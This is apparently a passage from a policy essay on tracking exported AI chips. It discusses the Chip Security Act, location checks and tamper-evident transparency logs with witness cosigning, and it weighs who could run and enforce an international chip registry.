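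Each option has a weakness that smugglers have already exploited or could exploit. Certification relies on the company's own staff, and prosecutors say that people inside Super Micro arranged the diversion of its servers. Dummies can fool an auditor who only looks at labels. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training and was reading the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, but the objection is sound, because the sampling arithmetic for inspections works only if the holder has no time to react. Location signals would expose a dummy, which has no key to sign with, but would miss a chip that its owner never connects to the internet.

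The newer wording that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern, but leaves the method to Commerce. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the bill's cost to private companies to stay below the statutory threshold for such mandates. That is plausible if Commerce accepts audits or signed statements, but the estimate is a weaker guide to what worldwide location signals would cost.

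The chip industry opposed the bill as technically premature. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted global-scale tests first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the test. It also points to working prototypes on H100 chips and to Nvidia's remark that location verification in software was "technically feasible to develop".

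Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has a stake in the bill, but his account fits what Nvidia did two weeks later, when it made its own location tool compulsory for some customers. That makes the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible hard to maintain. The industry's doubts about scale are more reasonable, and nobody has yet shown publicly how well the method works against a government trying to deceive it.

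In November 2026 the bill became one of three chip measures that Congress might add to its annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one they needed and cites a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders might release the package within days. They had not released it by 4 December, so the final wording could still differ from the June text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of the Act is likely to become law.

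The July 2025 draft would also let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current end user of each. Commerce would be the sole custodian of this chip registry, and the draft has no provision for detecting changes to the record.

### Logging each result as the landmark makes it

Location results need tamper evidence more than sales records do. If someone alters a sales record, the buyer may still have the invoice. But nobody can remeasure how fast a chip replied last March, so the landmark's files may hold the only record of it.

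In an append-only log, each entry would contain the chip's signed reply, the landmark's signed statement of the round-trip time, and the date. The operator would add the entry as soon as the landmark had the result. BIS, the customers and foreign regulators would keep the tree heads, so nobody could later change a round-trip time from 38 milliseconds to 1.2 without detection. A daily tree head is about a hundred bytes, so Nvidia could start publishing one almost immediately.

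The log can also help date the replies. If the landmark computes each challenge from the newest tree head and a fresh random number, the chip must have signed its reply after that head existed and before the first later head that covers the reply's log entry. The random number is necessary because tree heads are public. Without it, a chip in Shenzhen could sign the reply in advance and give it to an accomplice in Singapore, who would return it as soon as the landmark sent the challenge.

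A log alone cannot prove that it is complete, but if checks follow a fixed schedule, readers can see when one is missing. Suppose every registered chip is due for one check a day, and each morning the operator logs the list of chips it will check. In the toy log, a reseller in Singapore bought chip A-017 on 30 May. Its record might continue as follows.

| Date | On the day's list? | Round trip from the Singapore landmark | Chip must be within |
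|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Yes | 1.2 ms | 180 km |
| 2 June | Yes | 1.4 ms | 210 km |
| 3 to 11 June | Yes, every day | No reply | Unknown |
| 12 June | Yes | 38 ms | 5,700 km |

Anyone entitled to read these entries can see nine missing replies, followed by one too slow to show that the chip is still in Singapore. An operator who filled in the missing results on 13 June would have to add them after tree heads that outsiders already held. Without the morning list, a reader couldn't tell whether the chip had failed to reply or the landmark had never queried it. If an operator left a chip off the list, the list would contain fewer chips than the registry.

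This log would be much larger than a log of sales. Daily checks on ten million chips would create 3.65 billion entries a year, and an inclusion proof would contain up to 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Certificate logs handle similar volumes.

### What the log could not fix

The landmark measures the delay, so the chip's signature does not cover it. A dishonest landmark operator could enter 1.2 milliseconds for a reply that took 38, and the log would preserve the false figure just as it would a true one. Using several landmarks run by different organisations would make this harder, because every operator would have to falsify its measurement.

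A missing reply may also have an innocent cause, such as a failed chip, a lost connection or a move into storage. If chips failed at 5 per cent a year, the rate CNAS estimated for Nvidia's A100s, about 14 chips a day would stop replying in a fleet of 100,000. Smuggling 1,000 chips over the year would raise that to about 16 a day. Inspectors could recognise the rise only if they knew the normal failure rate precisely, and published rates vary widely, so they would have to see the failed chips, or at least a random sample of them.

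The log also would not show who is using a chip, since a rented chip still responds promptly from the right building. Nvidia says it is applying BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide, but compliance with those rules depends on customer records, which location checks do not cover.

### What a permanent record of locations would expose

A list of chip locations would be useful to thieves, foreign intelligence services and, in a war, anyone choosing targets. Even an approximate position could identify a site if only one large data centre lies within 30 km of it. Readers could learn from the daily results when a site opened, how fast it grew and when it lost power. If the log also contained Fleet Intelligence's data on power and workload, which are not needed to verify location, they could work out when a company was running a large training job.

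Concealing the entries, as messaging-key logs do, would hide them from outsiders but not from the operator, and outsiders could still count them to learn how many chips were due for checks each day. Publishing entries after two years might be acceptable for sales but would be unwise for locations, because a data centre stays in the same place for decades. Many foreign customers would also be uneasy about an American company keeping a lasting record. Nvidia has already had to deny Chinese claims that its chips contain kill switches and active tracking hardware, although Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* notes that the company has admitted operating data can reveal a chip's approximate location.

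The simplest protection is to log less. An entry could state only that a named chip had passed a check for its approved country, and include a hash of the full measurement combined with a secret random number. The owner would keep the measurement and the number and reveal both to an inspector on request. This would satisfy lawmakers who mainly want to know which country a chip is in. But if the owner lost or destroyed the measurement, inspectors could no longer verify the pass, so the registry would have to treat a failure to reveal the measurement as seriously as a missed check.

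## Who would run an international chip log

Nvidia and the US Commerce Department are both American, so readers in Beijing would have little reason to trust Nvidia's location records or the list of exported chips that the department may keep. An international log would need operators in several countries, and somebody would have to choose them.

### A worked example with four logs

The design below is a worked example with invented details. Most of its parts already exist in certificate, software and messaging logs.

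Four groups of countries take part: North America, Europe, China, and a group of states outside the other three. Each group hosts one log and three witnesses, and all twelve witnesses serve every log. The operators hide entries from outsiders, as messaging services do, and reveal them to the firms and regulators concerned. When a chipmaker finishes a chip, it enters the chip's identifier in two logs hosted by different groups. All later entries for that chip go into the same two logs.

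Suppose the European log and the fourth group's log both hold a record of chip A-017. The sale from the distributor to the cloud firm would go as follows.

1. The distributor signs a dispatch entry with the chip's identifier, the buyer and the date, and sends it to both logs.
2. Each operator checks that its log shows the distributor as the current holder, adds the entry and signs a new tree head.
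3. The witnesses check that the new head extends the old one. When nine of the twelve have signed it, the operator sends the distributor a receipt with the inclusion proof, the head and the signatures.
4. The cloud firm reads the identifier in the silicon and signs an arrival entry within seven days, which goes into the same two logs. If it doesn't, the regulators at both ends ask where the chip is.
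5. Anyone who later imports, repairs or hosts the chip asks for the receipts from both logs, and turns the chip away if they are missing.

If sellers could pick any two logs for each sale, the distributor could sell A-017 to one buyer through the European and Chinese logs and to another through the remaining two. Each operator would see only one sale, made by the chip's recorded holder. Certificates don't have this problem because the validity of one doesn't depend on the others. Requiring three of the four logs for every sale would also prevent double sales, since any two sets of three share at least two logs, but one more operator would see each sale. If one of a chip's two logs closes, the holder could name a replacement in the other, after a week's public notice so that anyone with a conflicting record can object.

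### Candidates for the job

An operator should be independent of the firms whose records it keeps, able to run the service, and hard for a government to coerce. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three counts.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Exposure to legal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Weak, since evidence of diversion can cost them sales | High, and they already have the identifiers | High, because they need export licences from their home government |
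| Governments | None where their own chips are concerned | Varies | Complete |
| An international body | Good, if no member dominates it | Would take years to build | Low in law, but the host country can seize its site |
| Universities | Good towards chip owners, weaker towards the state that funds them | Good at software, less used to round-the-clock service | High |
| Audit firms | Weak where chip owners are also clients | Used to confidential records, but would have to hire log engineers | High, in each country where they work |

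Audit firms are probably less suitable than they seem. Prosecutors say one of the men in the Super Micro case arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and a firm that audits a cloud company's accounts would not want to lose it as a client. A legal test of independence like the EU's for tobacco tracking would exclude firms with the worst conflicts of interest. Universities are better suited to running witnesses than logs, because a witness stores almost nothing and a few hours' outage does no harm if enough other witnesses are working.

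Government agencies could be suitable to run a log because the design needs operators who are independent of each other. An American agency and a Chinese ministry would be about as independent as any two organisations could be, and neither would help the other hide a shipment. Each would be a poor judge of its own country's chips, but together they would give more protection than two neutral companies that rent servers from the same cloud provider.

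An international body would be the natural choice if members could agree on where to put it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine this problem for neutral data centres, where two rival states would jointly check each other's AI computations. A site could have the status of an embassy, with its own guards, but the host could still take it by force and control which staff and equipment reach it. They suggest several sites in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close one. They would also let each side wipe the site's memory in an emergency. Wiping a log would be acceptable only if another operator had a copy, which is a good argument for the second log.

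### What an operator could do under orders

Every candidate except a treaty body must obey orders from some country's courts and security services, sometimes in secret. In the worked example, an operator under such orders could still do considerable harm.

| Order | Can the operator carry it out? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one firm's entries | Yes | The firm would, at once |
| Hand over the entries | Yes | Possibly nobody |
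| Shut down | Yes | Everyone would |
| Sign a second history for some readers | It can sign, but readers would reject the second history unless at least six witnesses had signed both | Any honest witness asked to sign both |
| Change or delete an old entry | Only in its own copy | The witnesses, at the next tree head |
| Drop an entry after sending the receipt | Only in its own copy | The witnesses, and the firm with the receipt |
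| Backdate a new entry | It can accept a false date, but the entry's place in the log shows when it arrived | Anyone entitled to read it who compares it with earlier tree heads |

A refusal could seriously harm the firm if it needed both logs to complete a sale. Google lets certificate logs reject some certificates, such as expired ones, but an operator must state its grounds when it applies for recognition and must not issue an SCT for anything it rejects. The rules for a chip log could go further and require the operator to sign each refusal and give one of the published reasons. An operator acting on a secret order would then have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and either would give the firm grounds to move the chip's record to another log.

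The design does nothing to stop leaks, and the second log makes them more likely because two operators see every entry. If the operators instead received only commitments, hashes that conceal an entry's contents, and the regulators kept the contents, the operators would have little to hand over. But they couldn't check that a seller holds the chip it is selling, so they would log a double sale, and it would stand until a regulator noticed. Governments that worry more about espionage than smuggling might prefer this version.

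Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that witnesses also make an operator's signing key less worth stealing. If readers also demand the witnesses' signatures, a thief has to show the forgery to honest witnesses or control most of them. The same reasoning applies to a government that uses a court order to force the operator to sign a second history. An official who understood the system would see that this would only leave signed proof of the attempt.

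Syta and colleagues also propose that witnesses compare each statement's time with their own clocks before signing. In a chip log, that would stop the operator, or a thief or ministry that had its key, from giving a new tree head last month's date.

A government can still give orders to the firms as well as the operator. If it told a chipmaker and a state-owned buyer to sign false entries, the signatures would be genuine and every proof would check out. Only an inspector who visited the chips could discover that the entries were false.

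### Three blocs and four

The worked example requires nine of twelve signatures because smaller arrangements have a weakness. If readers require *t* of *n* signatures, a split view takes at least 2*t* − *n* dishonest witnesses, and the log halts if *n* − *t* + 1 witnesses refuse to sign. With nine of twelve, those numbers are six and four, so a bloc's three witnesses could not cause either one on their own, even if they all obeyed their governments.

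| Witnesses | Signatures required | Needed for a split view | Needed to halt the log | What one bloc of three can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, in three blocs | 6 | 3 | 4 | Split it |
| 9, in three blocs | 7 | 5 | 3 | Halt it |
| 12, in four blocs | 7 | 2 | 6 | Split it |
| 12, in four blocs | 8 | 4 | 5 | Neither |
| 12, in four blocs | 9 | 6 | 4 | Neither |
| 12, in four blocs | 10 | 8 | 3 | Halt it |

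With three blocs, any signature threshold lets a single bloc either split the log or halt it. A bloc can split the log if the threshold is six or lower, and halt it if the threshold is seven or higher. With four blocs, a threshold of eight or nine signatures prevents a single bloc from doing either.

Adding witnesses would not fix the three-bloc version. Möller worked out on the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum that a safe threshold exists only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest, and one of three equal blocs is exactly a third. Syta and colleagues relate this to an old result about getting computers to agree when some of them send false messages, which is that tolerating *f* dishonest participants takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total. Their system collected signatures from about 8,000 simulated witnesses in roughly two seconds and compressed them into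 a signature of around 100 bytes. Three blocs of a thousand witnesses each would be technically easy, but any one bloc could still split the log or halt it.

But under the rule, the fourth bloc can be a single witness. Three blocs of three witnesses plus one outsider make ten, and if seven signatures are required, it takes four witnesses to split the log or halt it. The outsider could be a university, but it would have to be independent, since any bloc that controlled it would have four witnesses.

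### Whether chip diplomacy has four independent blocs

Chip diplomacy in 2026 has looked more like two camps than four. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that it had more than 20 supporting countries in June, when Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the EU joined too, partly hoping to depend less on China. In November, India and other partners agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had denounced the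 American chip bills.

If Europe and North America count as one bloc, that bloc has six of the twelve witnesses in the worked example. With a threshold of nine signatures, those six could split the log. Raising the threshold to ten would prevent that, but China's three witnesses could then halt the log.

Signing a trade declaration with Washington, however, is very different from agreeing to forge records for it. A split view needs secret cooperation from witnesses who would lose their reputations if it came out, and a Dutch university or a German standards institute would be unlikely to go along. Transparency.dev calls witness operators "reputational units", which is a sensible way to count them. A halt is much easier to organise, since allied governments can do it openly and call it a sanction. So there may well be four independent blocs when the risk is a split view, but probably only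 two when it is a halt, plus some countries that would prefer not to side with either.

This favours a rule that makes splitting as hard as possible and accepts some risk of a halt. Syta and colleagues note that readers can require signatures from each group instead of a total across all groups. Suppose a reader accepts a tree head only if two of the three witnesses in every bloc have signed it. Any two pairs of the three witnesses share at least one member, so a split view would require a dishonest witness in every bloc, and one honest bloc is enough to prevent it. This works with three blocs or with only the United States and China.

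However, any bloc can halt the log if two of its witnesses refuse to sign. Harack and colleagues make the same objection to systems that need every party's key, because every key holder gets a veto. This may not matter much for an agreement between the United States and China, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already gives both countries a veto over the body that would track the chips. A halt is also public and leaves the old entries intact. The members would need to agree in advance how long buyers may rely on the last good tree head, and whether sales stop or continue with paper records after that.

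### Who could refuse an unlogged chip

An international chip log matters only if firms cannot ignore it. Browsers can enforce Certificate Transparency because websites need visitors, but a chip works for anyone who has electricity and a copy of the software. Enforcement has to come from someone whose help the chip's holder needs and who refuses it for unlogged chips.

Chipmakers could inconvenience smugglers, but not stop them, by refusing warranty repairs, software updates or attestation (the remote check that a chip is genuine). Smugglers can do without a warranty and can get updates from any legitimate customer willing to pass on a copy. Failing attestation would hurt a cloud company whose customers ask for proof that their data are safe, but it would matter little to a laboratory training its own models.

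Licensing would be far stronger. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that run only while they have a current licence. A chipmaker that issued such licences could refuse them to unlogged chips, much as a browser refuses unlogged certificates. But the chipmaker, or a government that gave it orders, could also switch off data centres in any country that bought its chips. Harack and colleagues consider dividing the power to issue licences among several parties, but if all of them have to agree, an attacker who destroyed one party's key would prevent any further licences. No government is likely to accept these risks for its hospitals or armed forces, so a chip log shouldn't depend on licensing.

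Customs officers could check a receipt in seconds and hold back any chip without one. This would work on honest importers and careless smugglers, but officers wouldn't think to check a box falsely labelled "adapters". The checks would also give customs agencies a reason to delay a rival's deliveries and a detailed view of who was buying. An American-led version may be coming. Pax Silica plans a platform called Pax Pass to ease the movement of valuable AI supply-chain products between members. If it came to require logged chips, more than 20 countries might adopt the same rule, but Washington would control the platform.

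Licensing authorities, such as the US export-control agency BIS, can refuse the next sale to a buyer whose earlier chips are missing from the log. This is probably the best way to enforce the log, because large buyers need new chips every year or two. The Chip Security Act might also help. The version passed by a House committee in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. An append-only log would meet that condition more easily than new hardware would, though Commerce would still have to attach it to an audit or a location check.

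But the threat of refusal works only on countries that can buy the chips. Another bill that Congress may add to the defence act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal notes that Washington still allows the older H200 into China case by case. If Beijing expects to be refused anyway, it gains nothing from logging its chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats access to advanced chips as the main reason for countries to join such a scheme, and proposes that the agency share AI's benefits as well as police it. An agreement with China would have to offer something similar, or the log would cover America's customers but not the country that most worries its designers.

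Cloud companies and data-centre landlords could also refuse unlogged chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* compares computing providers to airlines, which must check passenger lists, and banks, which must check identities. A landlord that rents out space for servers could ask for the log receipts before connecting the power. Some cloud companies borrow money against their chips, so a lender would have its own reason to check that the borrower holds them. Cloud companies and landlords would gain little political power from the role, which is an advantage over the other candidates. But a government that wanted to hide chips would put them in its own buildings.

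### Who decides which logs count

Anyone who refuses unlogged chips needs a list of acceptable logs. Glasklar Teknik calls Sigsum's version of this list a policy. It is a small file with the public keys of the logs and witnesses and a rule for how many signatures are enough. Whoever writes that file has more influence than any log operator. On the web, a few browser makers write the list, which works because site owners mostly trust them to want a working web. No company or government has that kind of trust from both Washington and Beijing.

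If each customs agency set its own policy on which witnesses to trust, the protection against split views could disappear. Suppose American customs trusted only American and European witnesses, and Chinese customs trusted only Chinese ones. An operator could then show each agency a different history without any witness signing both. The members would therefore need a common list of witnesses.

The members could keep the list of approved logs in the logs themselves, so that nobody could change it quietly, and give a few weeks' notice of any change. Some violations would not need a vote. For example, anyone can verify that an operator has signed two conflicting tree heads, so the log could be suspended automatically while the members find out whether it was fraud or a mistake. The log's earlier receipts would have to stay valid during the suspension, or every chip registered there would be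 left without a valid receipt.

Other decisions would need a committee. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and can expand. They want to keep it small because an agreement is easier to change if fewer parties have to consent. A small council would be faster, but a council of two would deadlock whenever one member had an interest in keeping a bad log, and the countries hosting the other logs would have no say. Letting a majority of the blocs admit a log, and excluding the host bloc from any vote to remove one, would be slower but fairer.

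### The case for one keeper

This is a complicated system for a list of chips, and a single trusted body would avoid most of the complexity. It would need only one budget, one set of staff and one site to guard. Firms would send each entry once, nobody would have to decide which logs count, and a company with a complaint would know whom to sue.

A single keeper would also be better at finding smugglers, because it could read every entry and might link small purchases that a company made through subsidiaries in several countries. In the four-log design, nobody can read every entry unless the members appoint someone to do so, and that reader would be much like the central body they were trying to avoid.

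Confidentiality is also a fairly strong argument for a single body. Each extra operator is another place from which entries can leak, although a single body can leak too, as Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of doing. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution, but they think one is most useful when three or more states must follow complicated procedures together. They also say that such a body must be open enough for its members to trust it without revealing what they tell it.

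The difficulty is finding a body to run the log. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, says it may be hard to identify a third-party auditor that everyone trusts. Scher and Thiergart think verification is easier if export controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments then have to take part. That would also make a central body easier to set up, but a few powerful governments would probably control it.

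Outside witnesses would remove much of the difference between having one keeper and having several. A central body could hold all the records and publish a signed tree head every hour for witnesses in rival countries to check. It could then no longer rewrite an entry or show different histories to different members without witnesses finding out or taking part. Adding witnesses to an existing log is not hard. Syta and colleagues did it for Google's certificate log server by changing about 315 lines of code, in less than a week of one person's work, though a production version would need more work.

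Several operators would then add protection mainly against refusals and shutdowns. Allies enforcing export controls have little need for that protection and could reasonably settle for one operator and outside witnesses. Rivals need it much more, since either might one day order the operator on its territory to stop. They could start with two logs, one on each side, and enter every chip in both. The Scientific Advisory Board suggests beginning with cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting, because tamper-resistant chips are years away. Two logs and a handful of witnesses could be running within months, and the members could decide later whether to build an agency around them.
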